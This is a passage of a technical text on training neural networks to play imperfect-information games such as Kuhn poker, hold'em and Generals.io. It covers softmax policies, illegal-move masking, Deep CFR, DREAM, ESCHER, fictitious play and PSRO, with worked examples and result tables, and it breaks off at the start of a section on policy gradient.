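Many programs for single-player games train a network to predict the average payoff of each action and then take the action with the highest prediction. This fails when an equilibrium policy has to randomise, because the actions it mixes have equal payoffs. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker holds the Queen and faces an opening bet from an equilibrium player who sometimes bluffs. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips one time in four and loses 2 the other three times, which also averages −1. The equilibrium policy calls one time in three, but that fraction cannot be worked out from the two equal payoffs. A program that takes the higher prediction will always call or always fold, depending on small errors in the network. If it always folds, the first player can bet every Jack and earn 1/9 of a chip a hand instead of losing 1/18. Applying a softmax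 to the two payoffs does not help, since it gives each action a probability of 1/2.

The output therefore has to encode proportions. A softmax over freely adjustable scores does this, and so does the regret network of Deep CFR, because regret matching turns regrets of 1 and 2 into probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

A softmax can produce any probability except 0 and 1, since $e^z$ is positive for every score $z$, but seven of the twelve entries in the equilibrium table for Kuhn poker are exactly 0 or 1. With two actions, a probability of one in a thousand requires a gap of 6.9 between the scores, and one in a million requires 13.8. Training also slows as a probability $p$ nears 0 or 1, because a small change in the score changes $p$ by only $p(1-p)$ times as much. The small probabilities left on bad moves matter most when there are many actions. If each of 100 bad moves keeps a probability of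 0.001, the player makes a bad move one turn in ten. Regret matching avoids this because it can give an action a probability of exactly zero.

### Masking illegal moves

The network has a fixed list of outputs, and in most situations many of them are illegal moves. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives the example of the video game Dota 2, where the full list has 1,837,080 actions. The usual remedy is a mask, which replaces the score of every illegal action with a large negative number such as $-10^8$ before the softmax. Each illegal action's probability is then so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

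A mask also changes what the network learns. Suppose four actions all have a score of 1, and the program picks the first and receives a reward of 1. A policy gradient method, which makes actions with good results more likely, then changes the four scores in proportion to 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If the third action is illegal and masked, the other three each have probability 1/3, and the changes are 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the illegal action's score is not updated. Huang and Ontañón proved that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy, because in any given state the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable.

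The older alternative is to let the program try illegal moves and penalise it for them. Huang and Ontañón compared masking with penalties on a resource-gathering task in a small strategy game. When the program has two units, a randomly chosen square contains one of them 12.5 percent of the time on a 4×4 map and 0.35 percent of the time on a 24×24 map. With masking, the program scored 40 on maps of every size. With penalties, it could also reach 40 on the smallest map, but on the larger ones no size of penalty gave an average score above 1.

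A network trained with a mask still needs it after training, because it never learns to avoid illegal moves. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the score on the largest map fell to 17, and the program chose an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues trained a network to predict which actions are legal as well as which to take. With these predictions as the mask, the network scored 43.2, compared with 43.9 with the true mask.

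In games with known rules, the true mask is normally available, but it must not reveal hidden information. In phantom tic-tac-toe, a mask computed from the real board would show the player where the opponent's marks are, so the mask may exclude only cells the player already knows are occupied.

### One network or one for each player

If both players start from equivalent positions, a single network can play both sides and learn from both players' decisions in every training game. If the positions differ, the network's input has to identify which player is acting. In Kuhn poker, for example, the two players' equilibrium policies differ even when they hold the same card. With a separate network for each player, updating one does not change the other, but each learns only from its own player's decisions.

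In Deep CFR, Brown and colleagues use a separate regret network for each player and one shared network for both players' average policies. The shared network needs no input identifying the player, because the betting record shows whose turn it is.

### Two designs compared

Deep CFR's network for flop hold'em has about one parameter for every 10,000 information states. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) used a network 155 times larger for a game with far longer matches and many more moves to choose from.

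| | Deep CFR, flop hold'em | Generals.io |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 98,948 | 15.35 million |
| Input | Cards and 12 betting slots | 38 maps of 24×24 squares and two histories |
| Memory | Complete betting record | Hand-built summary |
| Body | 7 layers, with separate branches for cards and bets | 7-layer transformer |
| Output | One number per betting action | Nine scores per square, 5,184 in all |
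| Sharing | One regret network per player, one average-policy network for both | One network for both players |

Deep CFR's network represents each card as the sum of three learned vectors, one for its rank, one for its suit and one for the specific card, so what it learns about one nine can carry over to the other nines. It adds up the vectors of the cards in each group, such as the two private cards or the three public ones. Because a sum does not depend on order, the network doesn't have to learn that card order within a group is irrelevant. It does have to learn that relabelling the suits makes no difference, because each suit has its own vector. Each betting slot holds two numbers, one for whether an action has occurred and one for the size of the bet. Brown and colleagues did little tuning of this design. In flop hold'em, enlarging the network lowered exploitability only up to a certain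 size.

For Generals.io, the program keeps seven maps of things the player has seen earlier in the game. They include the positions of bases, castles and mountains, the last enemy army seen on each square, and how long ago it was seen. Another 14 maps record how the armies on each square changed over the last seven turns. The game also shows each player's total army and land, and the network receives the opponent's totals for the last 512 turns. These totals can indicate whether a hidden opponent is expanding or saving up for an attack.

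The transformer divides the board into 64 patches of 3×3 squares and processes them together with the histories. For each square, it scores passing and eight moves, which send either half the army or all but one unit in one of four directions. A mask removes moves from squares that the player does not own or that hold fewer than two units, as well as moves into mountains or off the board. The mask reveals no hidden information, because players can always see the squares next to their own.

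This input omits part of the full information state. The program keeps only the latest sighting on each square, and the 512-turn histories lose the opening of an average self-play game, which lasts about 730 turns. The input still retains enough information to locate hidden objects. Straka and colleagues examined the network's 56 attention heads, the components that determine how much weight each part of the input receives. After the two sides had met but before the enemy base was visible, one head put its greatest weight on the patch containing the base in 32 percent of turns, compared with 1.6 percent for a random guess. They caution that this does not prove the policy relies on that head.

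### When sharing hurts

Two situations can look alike in the input and still need opposite play. Suppose the players face state A or state B with equal probability. One picks a row and the other a column at the same time, and the row player's payoffs are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & -3 \\ -3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -3 \\ -3 & 9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let $p$ be the probability that the row player picks the first row. In A, the row player averages $12p - 3$ against the first column and $1 - 4p$ against the second. Both are 0 at $p = 1/4$, which is the equilibrium. In B, the averages are $4p - 3$ and $9 - 12p$, and both are 0 at $p = 3/4$.

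If the row player's network receives the same input in A and B, it has to use the same $p$ in both. For any $p$ between 1/4 and 3/4, the opponent's best response is the second column in A and the first column in B. The row player's payoffs are then $1 - 4p$ in A and $4p - 3$ in B, so the average loss is 1 throughout this range. For example, the row player loses 1 in each state at $p = 1/2$, and loses 0 in A and 2 in B at $p = 1/4$. The average loss is larger for values of $p$ outside this range. More training does not reduce the loss below 1, because the network's input is the same in both states.

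Self-play can hide this error. If the column player's network cannot distinguish the states either, both networks in effect play the average of the two matrices, with 5 on the diagonal and −3 elsewhere. In equilibrium, both players pick each action half the time, so the row player would win 1 per game on average in training. The same policy loses 1 per game on average to an opponent who can tell the states apart. The abstraction pathologies in Leduc Hold'em have the same cause.

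Partial separation removes most of the loss. If the row player uses $p = 0.3$ in A and $p = 0.7$ in B, the loss is 0.2 in each state. The method of Fu and colleagues gives each state a mixture of shared policies. With two shared policies, mixed 70 to 30 in A and 30 to 70 in B, this is the best result available. At 75 to 25, the mixture can match the equilibrium exactly. Fu and colleagues also use the mixing proportions to divide each state's regrets among the shared policies, so similar states influence each other most. In an ordinary neural network, the degree of sharing depends on the features it learns in training.

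Sharing helps when states need similar play. Let state A′ have payoffs of 10 and 0.9 on the diagonal and −3 elsewhere. Its value is also 0, and its equilibrium plays the first row with probability 3/13, or about 0.23. A network that uses 1/4 in both A and A′ loses nothing in A and at most 0.075 in A′. In return, every game played in A also improves the policy in A′, even if A′ has never come up in training.

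The same transfer can damage the policy in states that training has not yet reached. Zabounidis and colleagues describe a program that must walk down a corridor and then descend a staircase. Descending is impossible in the corridor, so without a mask every failed attempt lowers its score. Because the states share parameters, the score falls at the staircase too, before the program has ever been there. For networks with a linear last layer, they proved that after $T$ updates the probability of descending at the staircase is at most

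$$\frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of actions. $K_T$ grows with each update, and grows faster the more the staircase's features overlap with those of the states already visited. With 20 actions and $K_T = 5$, the limit is about one in 3,000. In the deep networks they tested, the features had correlations of 0.4 to 0.8.

A mask prevents this for illegal moves. However, the proof requires only that the action is worse than some alternative at every state visited so far. Training could suppress a legal move in the same way if it is bad in most situations and essential in a few, and no mask would protect it. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, keeps the probability above

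$$\exp\left(-\frac{r_{\max}}{\beta(1 - \gamma)}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the size of the bonus, $r_{\max}$ the largest reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. This guarantee can be extremely weak. With $r_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 0.01$, it is $e^{-10{,}000}$.

### Networks that take in a whole game

Another kind of network takes the payoffs of an entire game as input and predicts an equilibrium. This is useful when many similar games need solving, as in traffic routing, where payoffs vary with road conditions. The games must be small enough to write as a payoff table, which rules out even Leduc Hold'em.

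*Is Nash Equilibrium Approximator Learnable?* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why training a network to copy the exact solutions of many games works badly. First, a game can have several equilibria. In one example, both players get 0 for (L, U) or (R, D), the row player gets 1 and the column player 0.5 for (L, D), and these payoffs are reversed for (R, U). Both (L, D) and (R, U) are equilibria. If a network averages them, each player chooses by a fair coin toss, and either player could then gain 0.125 by deviating. (In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of two equilibria is always another equilibrium.) Second, a tiny change in one payoff can move the equilibrium from one action to another, so the correct answer can change abruptly.

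Duan and colleagues instead train the network to minimise the most that any player can gain by deviating:

$$L(\pi, u) = \max_i \max_{a} \left[ u_i(a, \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi) \right],$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies. A loss of $\varepsilon$ means that the prediction is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Computing it does not require a solved game, and it has no jumps. If no payoff changes by more than $d$, the loss of a given prediction changes by at most $2d$.

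They also proved a limit on how much worse the network can do on new games than on its $m$ training games, provided that both come from the same distribution. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the average loss on new games exceeds the average training loss by at most

$$2 \inf_{r > 0} \left\{ \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N(r)}{m}} + 2r \right\} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(4/\delta)}{m}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The covering number $N(r)$ measures how varied the available networks are. It is the smallest number of functions such that every network in the class is within distance $r$ of one of them. If $\ln N(r)$ grows no faster than a polynomial in $1/r$, then

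$$m \ge \frac{18}{\varepsilon^2} \left( \ln\frac{2}{\delta} + \ln N(\varepsilon/6) \right)$$

training games are enough to find a network within $\varepsilon$ of the best one in the class. This is what it means for the problem to be agnostically PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct"). The theorem assumes that training finds the network with the lowest training loss, which is usually infeasible for neural networks. Nor does it establish that the best network is good. Because equilibria jump, it is unknown whether any class of limited complexity contains a network with zero loss.

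The bounds are far too loose to explain the experiments. Duan and colleagues trained on about 17,800 games from each of several families, with 300 actions per player. With that many games and 95 percent confidence, the last term of the first bound alone is 0.089, while the measured difference between training and test loss was below 0.0001 in all five two-player families. By their estimate of the covering number, games of this size would require more than a billion training games for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, even if the predicted probabilities change no faster than the payoffs.

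On new two-player games, the average loss ranged from less than a millionth to 0.0003, compared with 0.26 to 0.47 for random policies. But some of these families of games are easy. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, both players name a sum of money and receive the lower of the two. Both asking for the minimum is always an equilibrium, so a network could do well by giving the same answer every time. The gain in speed depends on which algorithm the network is compared with. The network took less than half a second on each test set. The two algorithms with worst-case guarantees needed 27 to 150 seconds to match its accuracy, but replicator dynamics, a simple iterative method, needed only 1 to 4 seconds in four of the five families. It failed to match the network in the fifth, a voting game.

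### Starting an exact solver from a prediction

A predictor has no guarantee for any individual game, but its prediction can be the starting point for an algorithm that has one. Duan and colleagues tested two such algorithms. Neither returns a worse policy than the one it starts from, so both kept their guarantees when they started from the network's prediction instead of a random policy, and both finished sooner.

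A better starting point does not always shorten the search. In *The Right Solver at the Right Time*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the sum of the two players' gains from deviating in random general-sum games, with payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1. For games with three actions per player, an improved network reduced this sum at the start from 0.297 to 0.026, but with the same solving method it reduced the average over the next 200 payoff evaluations by only 26 percent.

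On the hardest 5 percent of games, where the solver stalls or cycles, a stronger starting point from another network reduced the average by only 2 to 9 percent. Keeping the weaker starting point and using a trained controller to switch between solving methods reduced it by 20 to 25 percent. Across all games, the stronger starting point and the controller together reduced the average by 27 to 44 percent, depending on game size.

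### Building in symmetry

The numbering of a player's actions has no strategic meaning, so swapping two rows of the payoff table should also swap their equilibrium probabilities. Sun and colleagues use a network that has this property by design. An ordinary network would have to learn it from examples, and a game with five actions per player has $5! \times 5! = 14{,}400$ equivalent numberings.

Duan, Ma and Deng (2023), in *Are Equivariant Equilibrium Approximators Beneficial?*, studied the benefits and costs of making a predictor symmetric. Any predictor can be made symmetric by running it on every renumbering of the game, translating the answers back and averaging them. They proved that this averaging never increases the covering number, so the bound on performance in new games is at least as good. If all numberings are equally likely, it also never increases the expected exploitability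 in two-player zero-sum games.

The drawback appears in games where players need to coordinate. Suppose two players choose between the same two actions, and each earns 1 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. Swapping the labels of the two actions for both players leaves the payoff table unchanged, so a symmetric network has to give both actions the same probability. It can therefore find only the equilibrium in which both players toss a coin and earn 1/2 on average, and not the two in which they each earn 1.

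The loss can be nearly total. Duan, Ma and Deng add a third action, which pays slightly more than 1/2 against either of the first two and a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ against itself. Coin-tossing is then no longer an equilibrium, because a player earns more by switching to the third action. A symmetric network can output only one equilibrium, in which both players choose the third action and earn $\varepsilon$ each.

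A correlated equilibrium avoids this problem by letting a coordinator draw a pair of actions and tell each player their own. The coordinator can pick "both play the first action" or "both play the second" with equal probability, which respects the symmetry and still gives each player a payoff of 1.

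## Training on regrets and on best responses

Training a network to copy equilibria requires an exact solver or a small payoff table, and neither is available for a large game. The alternative is to take a tabular algorithm with a convergence proof and replace its tables with networks. Deep CFR and its successors train networks to predict the regrets that counterfactual regret minimisation would store. Another family of methods trains networks to beat the opponent's past policies.

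### Deep CFR

In each round, Deep CFR updates one player and then the other. It first collects regret samples by external sampling, using 10,000 passes per player in flop hold'em. Both players choose actions by regret matching on the outputs of their current regret networks. At each of the updated player's information states, it records how much more each action earned in that pass than the current policy did on average.

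Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds the Queen, has checked and faces a bet, and both players still choose every action half the time. If the opponent holds the Jack, calling wins 2 and folding loses 1. The current policy averages 0.5, so the regret samples are +1.5 for calling and −1.5 for folding. If the opponent holds the King, calling loses 2 and folding loses 1, so the samples are −0.5 and +0.5. A network that minimises squared error learns the mean of the samples for each input, here +0.5 for calling and −0.5 for folding. The exact regrets in the table were 1/12 and −1/12. The network's values are six times as large, but regret matching depends only on proportions, so with either set of values the player always calls in the next round.

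The same holds over many rounds. Let $\rho_{-i}^t(s)$ be the probability in round $t$ that chance and the opponent make their part of the moves leading to $s$. Samples from round $t$ turn up in proportion to this probability, and their mean over all rounds approaches

$$\frac{R^T(s, a)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_{-i}^t(s)}.$$

The divisor is the same for every action at $s$, so it cancels out in regret matching. Dividing by it also makes the targets easier to learn, because the probabilities $\rho_{-i}$ are tiny deep in a long game and networks have trouble learning targets that differ by many orders of magnitude.

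After collecting samples, the program trains a new regret network from random starting parameters, using samples from all rounds so far. In flop hold'em this takes 4,000 training steps with 10,000 samples each. The program weights each sample in proportion to its round number. The memory holds samples from 40 million visits per player. Once it is full, the program uses reservoir sampling, which adds the $n$-th sample to a memory of size $m$ with probability $m/n$, replacing a random older one. Every sample collected so far then has the same chance of being in memory.

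A second network learns the average policy, because the convergence proof applies only to the average. While the program updates one player, it samples the opponent's moves from the opponent's own policy and stores the action probabilities in a memory at each state where the opponent acts. Each player's states therefore enter the memory in proportion to that player's own probability of reaching them, as the average requires. At the end of the run, the program trains the network to reproduce the stored probabilities.

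### How well it plays

In flop hold'em, Brown and colleagues measured a total exploitability of 37 thousandths of a big blind per game for Deep CFR. Neural fictitious self-play, an earlier method based on best responses, reached 47. These totals add both players' possible gains, so the averages per player are 18.5 and 23.5. Deep CFR was about as exploitable as a table that grouped the game's billion information states into 3.6 million clusters, and it needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than a lossless table. However, the sample count overstates the network's advantage, since most of the running time goes into training it. The compressed table for full limit hold'em, a much larger game, reached an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, so a table is still far more exact where it can be stored.

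Brown and colleagues also tested their method in full limit hold'em against tabular policies computed with three sizes of abstraction. The table below gives average winnings in thousandths of a big blind per game, each with a margin of error of about 2.

| | Against 3.3 million groups | Against 33 million groups | Against 330 million groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CFR | +6 | −6 | −11 |
| Neural fictitious self-play | −40 | −49 | −55 |

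Deep CFR beat neural fictitious self-play by 43. For comparison, the 2007 program Polaris, whose largest abstractions had about 300 million groups, beat professional players by about 52. Deep CFR's loss of 11 to a table of that size is small, especially for a method that needs no expert knowledge of which hands are similar. But match results may not reveal exploitability, as happened with the poker programs of 2008 and 2009.

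Brown and colleagues then changed one part of Deep CFR at a time in flop hold'em:

- Continuing to train the same regret network, instead of starting afresh each round, raised the final exploitability by about 50 percent. They suspect that the network gets stuck in a poor solution as its targets change.
- Playing every action equally often when all predicted regrets are negative, as standard regret matching does, also raised it by about 50 percent. Deep CFR instead picks the action with the highest regret. If the predictions are −0.01, −5 and −8, the first action may well have a positive regret that the network slightly underestimated, and equal play would choose one of the two bad actions two times in three.
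- With a memory that kept only the most recent samples, progress stopped once the memory was full, even when it could hold many rounds.
- Fewer passes per round slowed learning but led to the same final exploitability. Fewer training steps left the speed unchanged and made the final policy worse.

More game data thus shortened the run, while a better fit to that data improved the result.

### Getting an average out of networks

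Updating an average policy is simple in a table but not in a network, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their policies. Suppose two policies are equally likely to reach a situation, where one bets with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.999. Their average policy bets with probability 0.75. The scores that produce the two probabilities are 0 and 6.9, and averaging those scores gives a betting probability of 0.97. In a network with several layers, averaging parameters can produce a much larger error.

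Deep CFR's second network, which learns the average policy, adds its own approximation error. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) removes this network and instead keeps the regret networks from all rounds. At the start of each game, the program randomly picks one of them, with later rounds more likely, and uses it until the game ends. As with a table, this is equivalent to playing the weighted average, so the method reproduces the average policy exactly if the regret networks are exact. A network trained on the average policy may not match it even if it fits its data perfectly, because the finite memory that stores the data may miss situations or record them in the wrong proportions.

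The networks are small enough to store. In a version of flop hold'em with five public cards instead of three, Steinberger's full set of networks took 120 megabytes, while the memory for training an average network took about 25 gigabytes per player. Single Deep CFR beat Deep CFR in matches where both used the same regret networks, and it had lower exploitability in Leduc Hold'em. The two were closer in a larger variant of Leduc.

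The average network's errors grew as the hand went on. For each situation, Steinberger added up the differences between the two methods' probabilities over all actions. The mean total was 0.012 at the first decision and 0.175 after five actions. The policy itself tends to reach these situations, so the error in rarer ones may be larger.

Drawing one network per game does not give the probabilities themselves, which are needed, for example, to analyse a hand from the middle. To compute them, the program has to run every stored network on each of the player's earlier decisions in that hand. With 180 networks and five decisions, this takes up to 900 evaluations, compared with one for an average network. Keeping only a random subset of networks reduces the computation, but in Leduc exploitability then stopped falling and began to oscillate, even with 1,000 networks.

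### Learning from single games

External sampling tries several actions from the same position with the same hidden cards, which requires a simulator that can return to an earlier point in the game. Without such a simulator, a program can only play games from start to finish, and it gets the result of only one action at each decision.

A program that tries only one action at a time can still estimate regrets by dividing each payoff by the probability of having sampled that action, a correction called importance sampling. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 11, and the program tries each half the time. When it tries the first, it records 20 for the first and 0 for the second. When it tries the second, it records 0 for the first and 22 for the second. The estimated advantage of the second action over the first is therefore either −20 or +22. These estimates average to 1, the true difference,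 but the program needs many samples to find it.

Steinberger, Lerer and Brown (2020), in *DREAM*, reduced this noise with a network $Q$ that predicts the value of each action. The program corrects the prediction only for the action it tried:

$$\tilde{v}(h, a) = \begin{cases} Q(h, a) + \dfrac{\tilde{v}(h') - Q(h, a)}{\xi(a)} & \text{if it tried } a, \\[2mm] Q(h, a) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

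where $\xi(a)$ is the probability of trying $a$ and $h'$ is the history that follows. If $Q$ predicts 10 for both actions in the example, the estimated advantage of the second is 0 or +2. The average is still 1, and it would be for any $Q$, however inaccurate. The value network sees both players' cards, which is harmless because only the training process uses it.

DREAM matched Single Deep CFR in Leduc without needing a simulator, and needed about a hundredth as many samples as neural fictitious self-play. Without its value network, it did poorly. After several days of training in flop hold'em, DREAM was far less exploitable than neural fictitious self-play, as measured by training an opponent against each.

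Even with the value network, DREAM needs some importance weights to correct for how rarely its exploration reaches a given situation. If the player has three actions and makes half the moves at random, an action can have a probability as low as 1/6. After ten such decisions, the correction factor is up to $6^{10}$, or about 60 million. The bound on DREAM's regret contains a factor of this kind, which grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

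### Replacing the correction with a prediction

McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *ESCHER*, removed both kinds of correction. ESCHER takes the value network's predictions as they are, and its regret sample at a history $h$ in information state $s$ is

$$\hat{r}(s, a) = Q(h, a) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid s)\, Q(h, b).$$

While collecting samples, the player being updated follows a fixed policy that chooses each action with equal probability, and the opponent follows the current policy. The expected contribution of each round is then the true regret multiplied by $w(s)$, the fixed policy's probability of making the moves that lead to $s$. This factor is the same in every round, so it cancels out in regret matching and the program does not have to divide by it.

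McAleer and colleagues measured the variance of the estimated regrets over the first five rounds and tested versions with only one of the two changes to DREAM.

| Game | ESCHER | With DREAM's correction of $Q$ | With DREAM's reach weights | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.26 | 41 | 14 million | 46 million |
| Dark hex, 4×4 board | 0.18 | 130 | 310 million | 280 million |
| Dark hex, 5×5 board | 0.13 | 330 | 200,000 | 530 million |

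Part of the gap arises because dividing by small probabilities enlarges the regrets themselves as well as the noise. Still, the partly changed versions also played worse in the large games. ESCHER was about even with DREAM and neural fictitious self-play in phantom tic-tac-toe and beat both in 5×5 dark hex. In dark chess, where players see only part of the board, it won over 90 percent of games against each, but both opponents played no better than random there.

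ESCHER lacks DREAM's protection against a bad value network. If $Q$ is wrong, the regrets are wrong too, and more samples do not correct them. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses DREAM's approach rather than ESCHER's because accurate values take a long time to train.

The fixed policy also has a drawback. Rudolph and colleagues point out that uniform play makes it hard to cover the situations that matter. With ten options per turn, a particular sequence of six good moves comes up once in a million games. The same problem appears in ESCHER's regret bound, which is inversely proportional to the smallest $w(s)$ and so, in the worst case, still grows exponentially with the length of the game.

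### Discounting and clipping

Deep CFR and DREAM are based on an older form of CFR that adds up regrets, though they give later rounds more weight. Among the faster tabular variants, CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, and discounted CFR multiplies old totals by a factor below one. A memory of individual samples cannot reproduce a reset, because each reset depends on the total at that moment.

Xu and colleagues solved this by bootstrapping, which means using the previous network's output as part of the next network's target. In round $t$, the regret network learns

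$$\max\big(R_\theta^{t-1}(s, a),\, 0\big)\, \frac{(t-1)^\alpha}{(t-1)^\alpha + 1} + \bar{r}^{\,t}(s, a),$$

where $R_\theta^{t-1}$ is the previous network's output and $\bar{r}^{\,t}$ is a new regret sample, made less noisy by a value network as in DREAM. With $\alpha = 2$, a positive total keeps half its value in round 2, 80 percent in round 3 and 99 percent in round 11. The method resets the old total before adding the new sample, whereas the tabular versions reset the sum. Resetting noisy sums would distort the result. If the old total is 0 and two samples are +3 and −3, their mean is 0, but resetting the negative one first gives a mean of 1.5.

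The program can empty its regret memory after every round, because the previous network summarises the regrets from earlier rounds. It also continues training that network instead of starting again, which saves training steps. However, an error in one network becomes part of the next network's training target.

A predictive version trains another network on the latest round's regrets alone. It uses these as an estimate of the next round's regrets and adds that estimate to the total in advance, so the policy adjusts one round sooner.

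In eight small games, the largest with 81,027 information states, both versions reduced exploitability faster than DREAM and a single-game version of Deep CFR in most cases. Removing the value network, the bootstrapped totals or the newer update rule made the method slower in four of the games tested. Tuning may explain some of the difference from the older methods, because Xu and colleagues tuned their own method's discounting and averaging settings for the lowest final exploitability but mostly ran the older methods with settings from earlier work.

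In the flop hold'em tests, the policies played against five rule-based opponents, including one that raises with almost any hand and one that folds most hands. The big blind is 100 chips.

| Method | Average winnings per hand, in chips |
|---|---|
| Deep CFR, learning from single games | −7.8 ± 1.4 |
| DREAM | −2.0 ± 3.1 |
| Discounted version | 11.6 ± 1.2 |
| Predictive version | 11.3 ± 0.9 |

An exact equilibrium policy would not lose on average to any of these opponents when the players alternate seats, so the negative results show that the older methods' policies have faults. The positive results are weaker evidence of how close a policy is to equilibrium, and Xu and colleagues did not measure exploitability in this game.

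### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, uses best responses instead of regrets. In every round, each player computes a best response to the average of the opponent's past policies and adds it to their own average. In two-player zero-sum games, the averages converge to a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors start with rock and, if two moves are equally good, stay with the one they played last. They play rock once, then paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and so on. The latest policy is always a single move, so its exploitability is always 1, the highest possible. The average policy approaches playing each move a third of the time, but its exploitability takes about 6,600 rounds to fall below 0.01.

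A round of fictitious play takes little computation in rock-paper-scissors. In a large game, each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most. The opponent's average policy acts as the fixed environment, and the solution is a best response to it. Steinberger and colleagues needed 12 hours on six processors to train and test an approximate best response to one DREAM policy in flop hold'em. At that rate, 100 rounds of fictitious play would take 50 days.

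In neural fictitious self-play (Heinrich and Silver, 2016, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*), each player has two networks that learn at the same time. The first predicts the payoff of each action and almost always chooses the action with the highest prediction, which makes it an approximate best response. The second learns to imitate the first network's past choices and so represents the average policy. Because the networks learn together, the method doesn't have to finish each best response before starting the next, and each step requires only a game move and a share of two network updates.

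The best-response network should play well against the opponent's current average policy, so it learns from a memory of the latest 200,000 moves in Leduc. The imitating network has to represent all past best responses, so it learns from a reservoir of two million moves. Only the best-response network's moves enter the reservoir, since otherwise the imitating network would learn from its own moves.

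This creates a conflict over which network should play. If the players always follow their average policies, they face the right opponents but produce no best-response moves to imitate. Heinrich and Silver had each player use the best-response network in 10 percent of games and the average network in the rest. At 50 percent, progress stalled, probably because the opponents then played too differently from their average policies. Replacing the reservoir with a memory of recent moves made training diverge. The same change caused a similar failure in Deep CFR. In both cases, the memory had lost early rounds that belong in the average.

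In Leduc, the method reached an exploitability of 0.06, about the level of 1,000 rounds of exact fictitious play, and larger networks did better. Brown and colleagues later got a much lower figure with their own implementation, so the original result partly reflects its settings. Heinrich and Silver also reported that their policy approached the strength of the best programs in limit hold'em. The later matches do not support this well, since the method lost to the largest abstraction by 55, about the margin by which professionals lost to Polaris.

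### Double oracle and stored policies

Fictitious play gives every past best response equal weight, including the poor ones from early rounds. The double oracle algorithm instead stores the policies, records how they perform against each other in a payoff matrix, and weights them by finding an equilibrium of that matrix. Each player then computes a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture and adds it to the stored policies.

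Suppose a program has three stored policies for a game in which the players alternate seats. The entries give the average payoff to the policy in the row:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Policy 2 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Policy 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

In equilibrium, a player draws policy 1 with probability 1/3, policy 2 with 1/6 and policy 3 with 1/2 at the start of each game. This mixture breaks even against all three. The program now trains policy 4 against the mixture. Suppose policy 4 ties with policies 1 and 2 and beats policy 3 by 1, for an average gain of 0.5. The mixture's exploitability is then 0.5 if policy 4 is an exact best response, and may be higher if policy 4 is only approximate. Since policy 4 loses to none of the stored policies, using it alone is an equilibrium of the larger matrix. A policy outside the matrix may still beat it easily,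 and the program searches for one in the next round.

When no best response gains anything, the mixture is an equilibrium of the full game. In rock-paper-scissors, the algorithm starts with rock, adds paper, then adds scissors and stops. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that this is a worst case, because the algorithm has to add every possible move before it can stop. A large game has an astronomical number of possible policies, but many games have equilibria that mix only a few.

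Lanctot and colleagues' method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), trains each best response as a neural network and lets the designer choose how to mix the stored policies. Using only the latest policy gives iterated best response, which cycles in rock-paper-scissors. Equal weights give fictitious play, and the equilibrium of the matrix gives double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues preferred to give every stored policy at least a small probability. A network trained only against an equilibrium mixture may never see situations that other opponents would create, and so may play badly in them.

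Each round of PSRO requires a full training run per player, plus the games needed to fill in the matrix. If two players have 20 policies each, adding one policy per player creates 41 new entries. In limit hold'em, where a hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, estimating one entry with a standard error of 0.01 big blinds takes 250,000 hands, so all 41 take about 10 million. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove these simulations, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to make the training runs more efficient.

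Storing the matrix becomes a problem with more players, because $n$ players with $K$ policies each need $K^n$ entries. Lanctot and colleagues also built a parallel version that trains a fixed number of policies at once against slightly outdated copies of the others. It estimates the mixing probabilities during play instead of storing the matrix, so its storage grows with $n^2K^2$. For five players with ten policies each, that is about 2,500 units instead of 100,000.

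PSRO produces a collection of networks with a probability for each, so it shares Single Deep CFR's drawback when someone needs the action probabilities in a particular situation. A single network trained to imitate the mixture would be easier to use but would add error. Rudolph and colleagues cite this indirect route to a usable policy as one reason to doubt methods based on regrets and best responses. In over 7,000 training runs, the ones they tested did no better than simpler policy gradient methods.

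## Training by regularised policy gradient

The obvious way to train a policy network is to have it play against itself and make the actions that did well more likely. This method does not converge even in games as simple as rock-paper-scissors, which is why researchers turned to regrets and best responses. Adding a small regularisation term makes it converge, but to a policy slightly off equilibrium, and much recent research is on removing that bias.

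### Why plain self-play goes in circles

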